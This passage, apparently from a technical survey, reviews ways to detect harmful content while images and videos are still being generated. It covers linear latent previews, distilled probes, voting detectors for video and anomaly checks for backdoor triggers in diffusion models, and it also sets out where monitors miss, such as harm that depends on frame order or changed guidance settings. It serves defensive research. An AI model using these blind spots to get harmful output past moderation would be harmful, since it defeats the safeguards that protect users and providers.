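A generator's own decoder is a large network, and running it at several steps of every request would be slow. A crude decoder can be tiny. In *Decoding latents to RGB without upscaling*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a developer wanted to show users of Stable Diffusion 1.4 how their picture was progressing. The developer found that fixed weights, applied to the four latent numbers $z_1$ to $z_4$ at each position, give a recognisable image:

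$$\begin{aligned} R &= 0.298\,z_1 + 0.187\,z_2 - 0.158\,z_3 - 0.184\,z_4\\ G &= 0.207\,z_1 + 0.286\,z_2 + 0.189\,z_3 - 0.271\,z_4\\ B &= 0.208\,z_1 + 0.173\,z_2 + 0.264\,z_3 - 0.473\,z_4 \end{aligned}$$

A latent position with the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 gets 0.456 for red, 0.018 for green and −0.056 for blue, so its preview pixel is red. The preview has one pixel per latent position, which makes it 64 × 64 for a 512 × 512 image. The colours are slightly dull, but the developer reported that the method is over two thousand times as fast as the full decoder.

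The preview works because the latent channels behave much like colour values. Vass (2024), in *Explaining the SDXL latent space*, describes the four channels of Stable Diffusion XL as brightness, a cyan-to-red scale, a lime-to-purple scale, and pattern or structure. Vass's decoder for that model has 12 weights plus a constant for each of the three colours, 15 numbers in all.

FlowGuard's decoder has the same basic form. Yang and colleagues write it as an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

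$$\hat x = Wz + b$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared difference between this preview and the output of the generator's real decoder. In the formula, $z$ is the whole latent, flattened into a vector. For a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers and a preview of 128 × 128 pixels, $W$ would have 16,384 columns and 49,152 rows, or about 805 million weights. But the paper reports decoders with between 12 and 0.31 million parameters, so the team can't have fitted a matrix of this size.

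Four channels and three colours give 12 weights if the decoder uses the same weights at every position and has no constant term. Such a decoder still fits the formula, with $W$ almost entirely zeros and the same 12 numbers repeated at each position. The larger figure is harder to explain. A 16-channel latent would need only 48 weights under this design, so at least one of the decoders must do something more, perhaps combining neighbouring positions, but the paper doesn't explain this. Anyone rebuilding FlowGuard could reasonably start with the version that decodes each position separately.

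Shared weights also explain why 100 pairs of latents and images can be enough. A 1,024 × 1,024 picture has 128 × 128 latent positions, so 100 pictures give about 1.6 million examples for estimating 12 numbers. With the full matrix, each output value would have 16,385 unknowns and only 100 equations. However, Yang and colleagues base their claim about 100 pairs on how clear the previews look. They used 2,000 samples per generator for the detection experiments and report no detection result for a decoder fitted on 100.

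Squared error is a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. An engineer can solve for the best weights directly with standard linear algebra, although Yang and colleagues used an iterative optimiser.

The paper also argues mathematically that a linear decoder should suffice. Near any one point, a smooth function is almost linear, and the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the distance from that point. This is true, but the latents of different pictures can lie far apart, and the paper doesn't estimate how large the error gets. The previews are better evidence, because their subjects are recognisable even though the images are blurred and the colours are off.

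For diffusion transformers, a provider might also make a preview from the network's internal activations. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) reports that a linear map fitted by least squares on the last layer's tokens recovers most of the image structure. The map is meant to replace the decoder, but a safety check could use the same method.

### Noisy previews and blurred ones

FlowGuard applies its decoder to the noisy latent itself, and not to the predicted clean latent. If the latent follows the noising equation, a linear decoder turns it into

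$$\hat x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,Wz_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,W\epsilon + b$$

The preview is thus a faded copy of the finished preview with coloured noise on top.

Yang and colleagues reduce the noise with a low-pass filter. A Fourier transform rewrites the preview as a sum of waves, from broad ones that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry texture. The filter keeps the waves within a radius $r$ of the centre of the spectrum, deletes the rest and converts the result back into a picture. Random noise is spread over all the waves, while the broad ones carry most of what makes a picture recognisable. If the paper's setting of $r$ = 0.2 means a fifth of the spectrum's width, the filter keeps about an eighth of the waves and removes about seven eighths of the power of evenly spread noise. In their tests, 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or no filter. The filter also deletes small details and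 the fine structure of the noise, which a detector of abnormal sampling might need.

Decoding the predicted clean latent would remove most of the noise, but early previews would be blurred. Hong, Ge and colleagues (2025) study this in *DiffusionBrowser*, a tool that shows users a video before it is finished. They trained a small diffusion model on four-frame clips of a white dot that moves left, moves right or stays still. Early in a run, the model's clean estimate could show several dots or none, which never happened in the training clips. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of the outcomes that are still possible, and that average may not look like any of them. If a run could still end with either a knife or an umbrella in someone's hand, the preview may show a smear.

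Hong and colleagues reduce the problem by training four decoder branches that can each settle on a different possible outcome. A safety check could score all four previews and stop the run if any looked harmful, though nobody has tested this. The branches decode features from inside the video model and have several convolutional layers each, so they are bigger than FlowGuard's decoder. Yang and colleagues don't compare noisy previews with clean estimates, and it is unclear which would be the better input for FlowGuard.

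### Training from clean steps to noisy ones

FlowGuard's classifier is a vision transformer, a standard image-recognition network, pretrained to classify ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 23,000 runs from five generators, roughly eight times as many examples as IGD had. Qwen3-VL-32B, a large vision-language model, labelled each training run from its finished picture, and people labelled the test runs the same way. Every preview received the label of its run.

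The model was instructed to mark an image unsafe if there was any reasonable doubt, and one of the paper's examples of an unsafe prompt describes two women in leather dresses kissing. A service with a looser policy would have to relabel the data, or the classifier would block images that the service allows.

Training began with late steps, where the picture is almost clear, and moved towards noisier ones. The steps in the four stages were:

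- 49, 45, 40, 35 and 30
- 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25
- 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20
- 30, 27, 24, 22 and 20

Such a curriculum is used because a classifier that starts on very noisy previews may memorise accidental patterns in the noise. Without the curriculum, the F1 score peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49. With it, the score rose steadily from 0.75 at the noisy end to 0.95. But the comparison version trained on a fixed noise level, so it had little chance to learn what clear previews look like. The result therefore shows that the classifier needs to see a range of steps, but testing whether their order matters would require a version trained on the same steps in random order.

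A consistency loss penalises the classifier for giving different scores to previews from the same run. It is the squared difference between two scores, multiplied by 0.01. If a harmful run scores 0.9 at step 40 and 0.5 at step 25, the penalty is 0.0016. The ordinary classification loss for the score of 0.5 is 0.69, over 400 times as large, so the penalty has only a small effect on the classifier.

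In use, FlowGuard checks a few chosen steps and takes the highest score. Scores of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 give a final score of 0.6, above the usual threshold of 0.5. The service can flag an image as soon as one score reaches the threshold, without waiting for the rest. Taking the highest score catches content that becomes visible late, but each additional check adds another chance of flagging a harmless image. Yang and colleagues report results only for individual steps, so the accuracy of using the highest score across several steps is unknown.

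### How well one classifier serves nine generators

The main test used previews from step 20 of 50. The classifier had been trained on five of the nine generators. For the other four, Yang and colleagues fitted a linear decoder on unlabelled samples and left the classifier unchanged.

| Generator | In classifier training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | yes | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
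| Flux1 | yes | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Flux2 | yes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | yes | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | yes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | no | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-Image | no | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Z-Image | no | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | no | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The classifier did about as well on Qwen-Image and Z-Image as on the generators it had trained on, but it missed about a third of the unsafe images from Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5. Belonging to the same model family as a training generator doesn't predict the result. The classifier did badly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 even though Stable Diffusion 3 was in the training set, and it did well on Qwen-Image, which comes from another developer.

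The classifier may need a lower threshold on those two generators. Its precision there is still about 0.84, so a lower threshold could catch more unsafe pictures, though with more false alarms. Yang and colleagues don't give AUROC, so it is unclear how much that would help. A provider that adds a generator therefore needs some labelled runs from it to set the threshold, even though fitting the decoder requires no labels.

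F1 also doesn't show how often FlowGuard flags safe pictures. Its F1 scores on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 are nearly identical, at 0.88 and 0.90, but its false alarm rates differ. The Qwen-Image test set has 496 unsafe pictures and only 200 safe ones. The precision and recall imply about 432 correct alarms and 55 false ones, so FlowGuard flagged more than a quarter of the safe pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3, where the two groups were about the same size, it flagged roughly 8% of the safe pictures.

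Yang and colleagues claim that FlowGuard improves F1 by over 30% compared with existing methods. They tested it against Falconsai, a classifier for finished images, and two vision-language models, LlavaGuard-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. None of the three had been trained on noisy previews, and Yang and colleagues didn't retrain them, so one would expect a large gap. The comparison also can't show whether the filter, the curriculum or the linear decoder is responsible for the gap. An ordinary image classifier retrained on the same previews would have been a fairer comparison.

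Some of the baseline figures are also wrong as printed. On Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen3-VL is listed with 2% precision, 100% recall and 51% accuracy. These can't all be correct on a balanced test set, and precision and recall were probably swapped. Yang and colleagues left out IGD and Wukong because the data were unavailable and those methods don't transfer between models. We therefore don't know whether a preview beats the generator's own signals, even on a single generator.

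### Learning from the full decoder, then skipping it

Eungyeol Han and Jong-Seok Lee, in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), use a full-quality preview, mostly during training. They estimate the clean latent partway through a run, decode it with the generator's real decoder and pass the picture to two existing tools, the nudity detector NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. The combined score is 0.4 times the NudeNet score plus 0.6 times the moderation score. If NudeNet gives 0.9 and the moderation service gives 0.3, the combined score is 0.54, just over their cut-off of 0.5.

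This pipeline is too slow to run at every check, so Han and Lee train a small network, which they call a probe, to predict the pipeline's score directly from the clean latent estimate and the step number. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. The probe has about 400,000 parameters and learns from 5,000 ordinary runs. Part of its loss trains it to land on the correct side of 0.5, and a smaller part trains it to match the exact score. With the trained probe, a check needs no decoding or call to an outside service.

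The probe's AUROC was 0.96, and it missed 4% of the cases that the full pipeline marked as unsafe. These figures measure agreement with the pipeline, not with human judgement. If NudeNet and the moderation service both miss a hateful symbol, the probe will probably learn to miss it too, which Han and Lee list among the method's limits. They also don't report accuracy by step, so the average could hide weak results in the first steps, when the previews are far from faithful to the finished picture. The previews' similarity to that picture, measured with CLIP, a network that represents images by their meaning, passed 0.90 only by step 35 of 50, though a preview can reveal nudity well before that.

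The probe takes latents as input, unlike FlowGuard's classifier, so a 16-channel generator needs a different probe from a four-channel one. Han and Lee didn't test whether one probe could work for two generators with the same latent shape.

### Redirecting a run instead of stopping it

Han and Lee use the probe's score to steer the run towards a safe picture. In addition to the usual predictions with the user's prompt and with an empty prompt, the generator makes one for an unsafe concept. Subtracting the empty-prompt prediction from each of the other two leaves a prompt direction and an unsafe direction. Where the two have the same sign, the prompt is pushing the latent towards the unsafe concept. The correction $d$ is then the smaller of the two values, and it is zero wherever the signs differ or the unsafe value is below 0.05 in size. The generator continues with

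$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{guided}} - 3\,a\,d$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength. If the prompt direction at one location is 0.3 and the unsafe direction is 0.2, then $d$ is 0.2, and a strength of 0.5 subtracts 0.3 from the guided noise. With the guidance scale of 7.5 that Han and Lee use, the prompt had contributed 2.25 at that location, so most of its influence survives.

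A second small network, the policy, sets $a$ at every fifth step from 5 to 45. It receives the probe's score, the step number and summary statistics of the latent and the predicted noise, and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Han and Lee train it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from rewards. The reward rises when the probe's score falls, and drops for strong interventions or for moving far from the original run. At the end, the policy gains more reward if the picture is attractive, matches the prompt and passes the full pipeline. The generator's weights never change, but each generator needs its own policy, trained over 20,000 runs.

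The table gives the share of images that the full pipeline still marked as unsafe, first for 647 ordinary I2P prompts and then for adversarial versions of them. SAFREE is an earlier method that moves the encoded prompt away from harmful concepts.

| Generator | Unmodified | SAFREE | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41% / 49% | 21% / 20% | 21% / 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42% / 47% | 20% / 22% | 19% / 20% |
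| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 44% / 52% | 23% / 23% | 23% / 19% |

The policy and SAFREE both roughly halve the share of unsafe images on ordinary prompts. The policy does better on adversarial prompts, but only by two to four percentage points. The gap on ordinary prompts may be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the policy's result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 21% in the main comparison but 19% in a later one, and the seven harm categories average about 19%. The policy also trained on the tools that produce these scores, so Han and Lee repeated the test with Q16, a separate image classifier, and got 20% for the policy and 23% for SAFREE on the same generator.

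The policy reduces image quality a little less than SAFREE does. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy raised FID from 14.4 to 15.8, while SAFREE raised it to 17.1. Han and Lee don't report how often the policy intervenes on harmless prompts, which a provider would need to know before altering its customers' pictures.

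Step-by-step feedback from the probe made the policy safer. When Han and Lee trained it on the final reward alone, 31% of images on ordinary prompts were unsafe, compared with 19% for the full method in the same comparison. The interval between checks also matters. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, acting every five steps left 21% unsafe, and acting every six left 34%. Han and Lee attribute the jump to unsafe content spreading between checks, but it is very large for one extra step, so the test is worth repeating before anyone relies on the exact interval.

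A single strength and a single unsafe direction may also not be enough when a prompt combines, say, nudity with gore. *ASCG* (2026) uses the gradients of a latent classifier to find the regions responsible for the harmful content, then pushes the latent away from that content mainly in those regions.

Even on runs the policy had altered, the probe missed only 6% of unsafe cases. About half of the unsafe images on ordinary prompts still got through, so the correction is probably the weak part. A provider could use the probe's last score to stop any run the policy failed to fix. Han and Lee don't test this, but *InGuard* has a similar fallback. It softens the encoding of a risky prompt before generation starts, and its latent detector stops the run if harmful content still appears. Its developers report that 97.9% to 98.8% of results across five generators were safe on their own benchmark.

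## Checking a video while it is being generated

Video generators take much longer than image generators, so a provider saves more time by stopping a bad run early. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Pang, Xiong and colleagues tested three open video generators. The slowest, MagicTime, took 85.4 seconds per sample, or about 1.7 seconds for each of its 50 denoising steps. Larger models are far slower. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 seconds per step for Wan2.1-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, generating an 81-frame clip at 720p. At that rate, 50 steps take about 56 minutes, and stopping after step 10 saves about 45 minutes.

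A video latent is larger than an image latent because it also has a time axis. The latents in *LatSearch* (2026) have a quarter as many frames as the video and an eighth of its height and width. At that compression, a 49-frame clip of 480 × 720 pixels has 13 × 60 × 90 = 70,200 latent positions, 17 times as many as a 512 × 512 image. With 16 channels, flattening the latent as IGD does would give a classifier 1.1 million inputs.

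Pang and colleagues' method, Latent Variable Defense (LVD), estimates the finished video at each early step and combines a series of classifiers' votes on the estimates.

### The videos and their labels

Pang and colleagues started with all the prompts in I2P and 904 prompts that another team had collected from 4chan and Lexica, for a total of 5,607. They ran these through MagicTime, removed duplicates and badly made clips, and kept 2,112 candidate videos. They grouped the videos into 23 clusters by appearance, and three of the researchers described ten videos from each cluster. They derived five categories from these descriptions: distorted or weird, terrifying, pornographic, violent or bloody, and political.

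They then recruited 600 people in the United States to judge the videos. The 403 who passed an attention check judged 30 videos each, giving 12,090 judgements. This averaged nearly six per video, although some videos had only two raters. Based on these judgements, 937 videos were labelled unsafe, many in more than one category. The researchers labelled the videos from the other two generators, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, themselves, using the raters' judgements as a guide.

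LVD's human labels are a strength, since Wukong and FlowGuard take theirs mostly from AI models. But the largest category, with 590 of the 937 videos, is "distorted or weird", which includes the twisted faces that older generators often produce by accident and that few providers would ban. A detector that had learned to recognise badly drawn faces could do well on this test but be of little use on a generator that draws faces properly. The political category has too few videos, with only 39 from MagicTime, about 31 of which would be available for training. LVD detected political videos less reliably than the others when it used only a few steps.

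### Fifty steps and a vote

At each step, LVD computes the predicted clean latent and passes it to a detector trained for that step. Each detector consists of VideoMAE, a pretrained video-recognition network, with new classification layers on top. Pang and colleagues trained one detector for each combination of the 50 steps and five categories, or 250 per generator. Each took less than ten minutes to train, or less than 42 hours in total. A provider that inspects only the first five steps needs only 25 detectors.

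The provider chooses how many steps to inspect, η, and what share of them must vote "unsafe", λ. If $s_i$ is 1 when the vote at step $i$ is "unsafe" and 0 otherwise, LVD raises an alarm when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\eta} s_i \ge \lambda\,\eta$$

Suppose η is 5 and the votes are unsafe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, unsafe. Four votes are unsafe. With λ = 0.6, the alarm requires 3 unsafe votes, so LVD stops the video. With λ = 1, it requires all 5, so the video continues.

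Pang and colleagues don't explain how the five categories combine into one vote per step. Presumably a step counts as unsafe if any of its five detectors flags the video, but that would raise the false alarm rate. If each detector wrongly flagged 7% of harmless videos, independently of the others, the five together would flag 30%. This may be why the vote after a single step flags 32% of harmless MagicTime videos, even though Pang and colleagues describe the individual detectors as almost perfect at that point. The near-perfect results also come from different data than the final evaluation.

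The paper is also inconsistent about what the detectors receive. The text says they take the predicted clean latent, but the printed algorithm first runs that latent through the generator's decoder. The same line appears in the preprint, *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024), and the listed input resolution of 512 × 512 also suggests decoded frames. LVD therefore acts before the final decode but still has to decode at every step it inspects. Pang and colleagues don't report how long that takes. On CogVideoX-5B, a newer video model, Kwon and colleagues measured about 4 seconds per decode, roughly as long as a denoising step. At that ratio, inspecting five steps would lengthen every harmless run by about 10%, and inspecting 20 would lengthen it by about 40%.

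To save time, Pang and colleagues suggest flagging a video as soon as the share of unsafe votes so far reaches λ. As written, this rule defeats the purpose of voting, because a single unsafe vote at step 1 makes the share 100%. On MagicTime, it would stop at least 32% of harmless videos.

A provider can instead stop checking a video once the remaining votes can't change the result. With η = 20 and λ = 0.6, twelve unsafe votes are enough to raise an alarm, and nine safe votes are enough to rule it out. With λ = 1, a single safe vote rules out an alarm. About two thirds of harmless MagicTime videos get a safe vote at step 1, so with η = 5 the average harmless video would need fewer than two decodes.

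### How accurate it is, and how much time it saves

The table gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate for selected settings. Each test set had equal numbers of unsafe and harmless videos.

| Steps inspected (η) | Votes needed (λ) | MagicTime | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only vote | 95% / 32% | 98% / 27% | 89% / 46% |
| 3 | all | 91% / 10% | 89% / 7% | 80% / 13% |
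| 5 | all | 87% / 5% | 85% / 3% | 75% / 7% |
| 10 | all | 84% / 1% | 81% / 1% | 69% / 5% |
| 20 | 60% | 99% / 2% | 95% / 12% | 94% / 13% |
| 20 | all | 81% / 0% | 74% / 0% | 66% / 0% |

Requiring every detector to flag a video makes false alarms rarer as η grows, but it also lets more unsafe videos through, because one detector's mistake is enough to clear a video. A 60% vote over 20 steps can still flag an unsafe video when eight detectors miss it, and it works much better.

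The votes are far from independent. If five detectors each had MagicTime's step-1 error rates and made their mistakes independently, all five would wrongly flag a harmless video 0.3% of the time and catch an unsafe one 77% of the time. The actual figures are 5% and 87%. When one detector wrongly flags a harmless video, its neighbours evidently tend to do so too, which is unsurprising because consecutive estimates of the same video look much alike. Inspecting more steps therefore adds less new evidence than the same number of independent votes would.

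VideoCrafter has the weakest results at every setting up to ten steps. In the 2024 preprint, its individual detectors were about 80% accurate at step 1 and about 95% accurate from step 2 onward. Its first estimate of the clean video is chaotic, while those from MagicTime and AnimateDiff already show rough outlines.

The abstract reports a tenfold time saving and an accuracy of 0.99 on MagicTime, but these come from different settings. Stopping after five of 50 steps cuts sampling time from 85.4 seconds to about 8.5, but accuracy is then 0.91 and 13% of unsafe videos get through. Reaching 0.99 takes 20 steps, or 34 seconds, so the saving is at most 2.5-fold. The extra decoding reduces both savings.

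Only the runs that LVD stops save any time. Suppose 1,000 people ask MagicTime for a video and ten of the results would be unsafe. With η = 5 and λ = 1, LVD stops about nine of the ten and saves 11 minutes out of nearly 24 hours of computing. If a decode takes as long as a denoising step, checking the harmless videos takes roughly 50 minutes, even when the provider stops counting at the first safe vote. LVD would also wrongly stop about 50 harmless videos. Not counting those, checking would save as much time as it takes only if around 5% of requests were unsafe. With ordinary traffic and a full decoder, an early check probably won't save computing time, though a provider might still want one for other reasons.

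Pang and colleagues compared LVD with Unsafe Diffusion, an earlier filter for finished images, which they rebuilt with VideoMAE to classify finished videos. On MagicTime, the rebuilt filter detected 98% of unsafe videos but also flagged 44% of harmless ones. LVD, at η = 20 and λ = 0.6, detected 99% of unsafe videos and flagged 2% of harmless ones.

LVD's improvement over the output filter probably comes from combining many votes under a stricter rule rather than from checking early. It would be surprising if an unfinished video were easier to classify than a finished one, and LVD's step-1 vote, like the output filter, has a high detection rate but many false alarms. Pang and colleagues don't report the output filter's results at a stricter threshold or with several classifiers voting, so their comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

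The size of the evaluation sets is another reason for caution. Pang and colleagues say they set aside 20% of the unsafe videos. For VideoCrafter, that would be 186 of 931, but the evaluation set contains 307, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The results would be inflated if some of those videos were also in the training data, which readers can check by looking for overlap in the released dataset before relying on the results.

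Pang and colleagues tested LVD on adversarial prompts and in combination with other filters. They also put the names of five famous people into pornographic prompts, and LVD detected 78% to 98% of the resulting videos, depending on the person and the generator. However, it would let through harmless-looking fakes of the same people.

### Starting from an uploaded picture

Many services can animate an uploaded picture. Pang and colleagues gave AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter 200 unsafe images and kept the 180 videos from each that were well made and harmful. They reused the detectors trained on videos made from text. The table shows the detection rates at η = 20, first for videos made from text and then for videos made from an image.

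| Votes needed (λ) | AnimateDiff | VideoCrafter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 99% |
| 60% | 95% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| all | 74% → 21% | 66% → 58% |

At λ = 0.6 and high η, detection exceeded 95% for VideoCrafter, as the paper's text states, but not for AnimateDiff, where LVD missed 13% of unsafe videos, up from 5%. With a unanimous vote, AnimateDiff's detection rate on these videos fell to 61% at η = 3 and 24% at η = 10, so most of the mistaken safe votes come early. A minority of detectors that don't transfer can greatly reduce detection under a unanimous vote while having a limited effect under a 60% vote. A provider that offers both kinds of generation should avoid requiring unanimity, or retrain the detectors on both.

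On AnimateDiff, the lenient 30% vote flags 41% of harmless videos made from text, although it looks best in this table. Pang and colleagues didn't test harmless uploads, so the false alarm rate on those requests is unknown. An uploaded photograph of a beach, for example, could produce early estimates quite unlike those in the training data.

A provider also can't solve the problem by checking only the uploaded image. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) pairs starting frames with text prompts in ten categories of harm because the danger can depend on how the two interact. For example, a picture of two people in a kitchen could become a video of a cooking lesson or a stabbing, depending on the prompt.

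### Harm that depends on the order of frames

A video can be harmful even when every frame looks fine. A clip of a man pushing another man to the ground may contain much the same frames as a clip of him helping the man up, but in the opposite order.

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies services that moderate video with tools made for images. Its model service samples eight of a clip's 97 frames and blocks the clip if any of them looks unsafe. Some harmful clips passed because the unsafe frame fell between the samples, and scoring every frame would catch those. But in about two thirds of the harmful clips that passed, no frame looked unsafe to the checker. Scoring every frame can't catch these, because the highest frame score doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

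In a study, 110 participants chose to block 71% of the clips that had passed the checker, but only 16% of the same clips with the frames shuffled. A detector that takes frame order into account is still weak, but it distinguished the clips from their shuffled versions with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with exactly 0.5 for a frame-by-frame checker.

These tests used finished videos, but the same limitation applies to unfinished ones. If a provider applied FlowGuard's image classifier to each frame of a video preview and took the highest score, it would miss harm that depends on the order of the frames. LVD's detectors process several frames together, so they could in principle learn from the order. The experiments don't show whether they do, because nudity, blood and distorted faces are all visible in a single frame. Pang and colleagues also formed their clusters from the average of each video's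 frame features, which discards the order, so harm that depends on it was unlikely to become a category. A provider can test whether its own detector uses frame order by shuffling the frames of a preview and checking whether the score changes much.

### Newer video transformers

The three generators in the LVD tests date from 2023 and 2024. AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter add motion layers to Stable Diffusion. MagicTime apparently does too, although Pang and colleagues also describe it as a diffusion transformer. Newer open models such as CogVideoX and Wan are transformers that process a whole clip as one collection of tokens.

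No well-known harm detector both runs inside one of these models and has published results comparable to LVD's. The in-generation detectors that Li and colleagues review were all built for images, as might be expected in a paper about image generators. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) cites a paper titled *Latent space probing for adult content detection in video generative models*, so at least one team seems to have worked on the problem. Better-known work on these models has other goals, but much of it would help someone building a detector.

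Kwon and colleagues' system stops generating a video if it is turning out badly or doesn't match its prompt. A network with 59,000 parameters converts the predicted clean latent into a small preview video in 19.7 milliseconds. ViCLIP, a network that scores how well a video matches a text, takes another 19.5 milliseconds. Twenty checks take 0.8 seconds, whereas 20 runs of CogVideoX-5B's own decoder take about 80 seconds. The system keeps checking until the score settles, on average at step 11 of 50 on CogVideoX-5B and step 10 on the small version of Wan2.1. The preview network for the small version worked on Wan2.1's 14-billion-parameter version without retraining, because the two versions share a decoder.

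A provider could replace the text-matching score with a harm classifier and avoid most of LVD's decoding computation. Kwon and colleagues don't test this, and the preview may lose some of the evidence. The preview has one frame for each latent frame, so a 49-frame clip becomes 13 frames, and a very brief event could disappear. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that fast scorers miss subtle faults in motion. The system worked about as well when they replaced ViCLIP with an image-based scorer, which suggests that the system makes little use of movement.

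The classifier would also need training on early previews. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers decoded the clean estimate at every step of 40-step runs and scored it with a model built to judge finished videos. At noisy steps, the scores differed substantially from the clean videos' scores. Kwon and colleagues found that their text-matching score becomes informative within about ten steps, so the size of the problem may depend on what the classifier measures.

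A provider may not need a separate detector for every step. *Through the PRISM* (2026) presents a scorer that uses the early layers of a frozen video transformer and takes the step number as an extra input, so one network of 21.8 million parameters works at every step. It predicts which videos people will prefer, and at high noise levels it outperforms scorers that need decoded frames. If the same design worked for detecting harmful videos, one network could replace LVD's 250 without any decoding.

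There is some evidence that it would. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, generated videos with CogVideoX, Wan 2.1 and Allegro, another video transformer, and labelled them with an existing safety classifier. They then averaged the activations $h$ at one layer over all $S$ tokens and the first $K$ steps, and looked for the direction $\delta$ along which the averages depend most strongly on the labels. Projecting a new run onto that direction gives a single number:

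$$\text{score} = \delta^\top r,\qquad r = \frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{S} h_{k,j}$$

Safe videos tend to score higher than unsafe ones. Kundu and colleagues report that a linear boundary separates the activations of safe and unsafe videos even early in generation, but doesn't separate their latents. A simple detector for these models should therefore use activations rather than latents.

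They use the direction to steer runs towards safe content, not to raise alarms. A layer about halfway through the network works best for steering, because the layers after it still have to act on the change. But the information about safety keeps increasing with depth, and a detector doesn't need to influence anything, so a later layer might work better for detection.

Averaging over every token would weaken a video detector. If one second of a ten-second clip is violent, that second's tokens make up only a tenth of the average. The detector would probably need something like Wukong's attention layer, applied across time as well as space.

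## Flagging abnormal sampling without examples of harmful content

A detector trained on harmful examples can only predict the kinds of harm labelled in its training data. The detectors in this section learn from ordinary requests alone and flag runs that deviate from them, so they test whether sampling was manipulated rather than what the output will show. Researchers mostly evaluate them on backdoors, because a researcher who plants a backdoor knows exactly which requests trigger it.

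### Testing the starting noise

The simplest check uses the latent before the first denoising step. In an ordinary text-to-image run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its 16,384 numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The provider can add up their squares. This total (the squared length) has a mean of 16,384 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 16,384), or about 181. Scaling the latent up by 5% raises the total to about 18,063, more than 9 standard deviations above the mean. Scaling it up by 1% adds only 1.8 standard deviations and would pass. The test is more sensitive on larger latents. With 262,144 numbers, scaling up by 1% adds about 7 standard deviations.

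A test of length alone would miss some changes. If someone adds 0.05 to every number in the latent, the squared length rises by about 41, less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but the average of the numbers moves by 6.4 of its own standard deviations. Copying the left half of the latent onto the right half leaves both the length and the average unremarkable, but a test for correlation between positions would easily catch it. A provider would want all three tests, and they take almost no time.

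These tests catch noise that is malformed or that someone has altered. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, describe an earlier detector, DisDet, that applies the idea to generators that take no prompt, where a trigger changes the statistics of the starting noise. In the text-to-image backdoors discussed below, the trigger is in the prompt or in how the text encoder processes it, and the starting noise is ordinary.

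The tests also cannot catch an ordinary seed that a user chose for its result, because the noise it produces has the same statistics as any other random draw. The tests are useful only where a service accepts a latent from outside. A provider that generates the noise itself doesn't need them, even if it does so from a seed the user supplies. Image-to-image requests would need a separate baseline because they don't start from pure noise.

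### Measuring the change from step to step

To detect a trigger in the prompt, the provider has to look at the run itself. Wang and colleagues' proposed detector, TNC-Detect, computes the mean squared difference between the noise predicted at each step and at the previous one. This difference stays close to a typical value for each step on ordinary prompts but jumps at certain steps on triggered ones, presumably because the backdoor steers the run towards a different picture.

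The provider runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the difference at each step. The alarm threshold is

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

and a single step above its threshold is enough to flag the request. A constant $k$ of 3 seems natural, but it flags too many harmless requests when there are many steps to check. If the differences were normally distributed, one step would exceed the threshold 0.135% of the time. Thirty independent steps would give a false alarm on 4% of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues therefore let $k_t$ vary from 2.5, at steps where ordinary runs differ a lot, to 6, at steps where they hardly differ. Suppose an early step has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and a later one has 0.01 and 0.002. The thresholds are then 0.10 and 0.022.

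The method needs only a log of predicted noise, so an outside auditor could run it without access to the model's weights. It also adds almost no computing time, because the generator produces these predictions anyway. Wang and colleagues report that detection takes 8.3 steps on average. That figure almost certainly excludes harmless requests, because the detector has to monitor those to the end of its window.

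An ordinary change of settings can weaken detection. When Wang and colleagues built the baseline at a guidance scale of 7.5 and then generated at other scales, detection got much worse, because guidance changes the size of the predicted noise. Building the baseline at the matching scale restored detection. That is easy for one setting, but users can often change several. Five guidance scales, four samplers and three step counts make 60 combinations, which would require 30,000 baseline runs at 500 prompts each. The provider might need fewer, since detection in the same paper still worked across samplers and step counts, but add-on weights would still multiply the number.

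### Learning how an ordinary run unfolds

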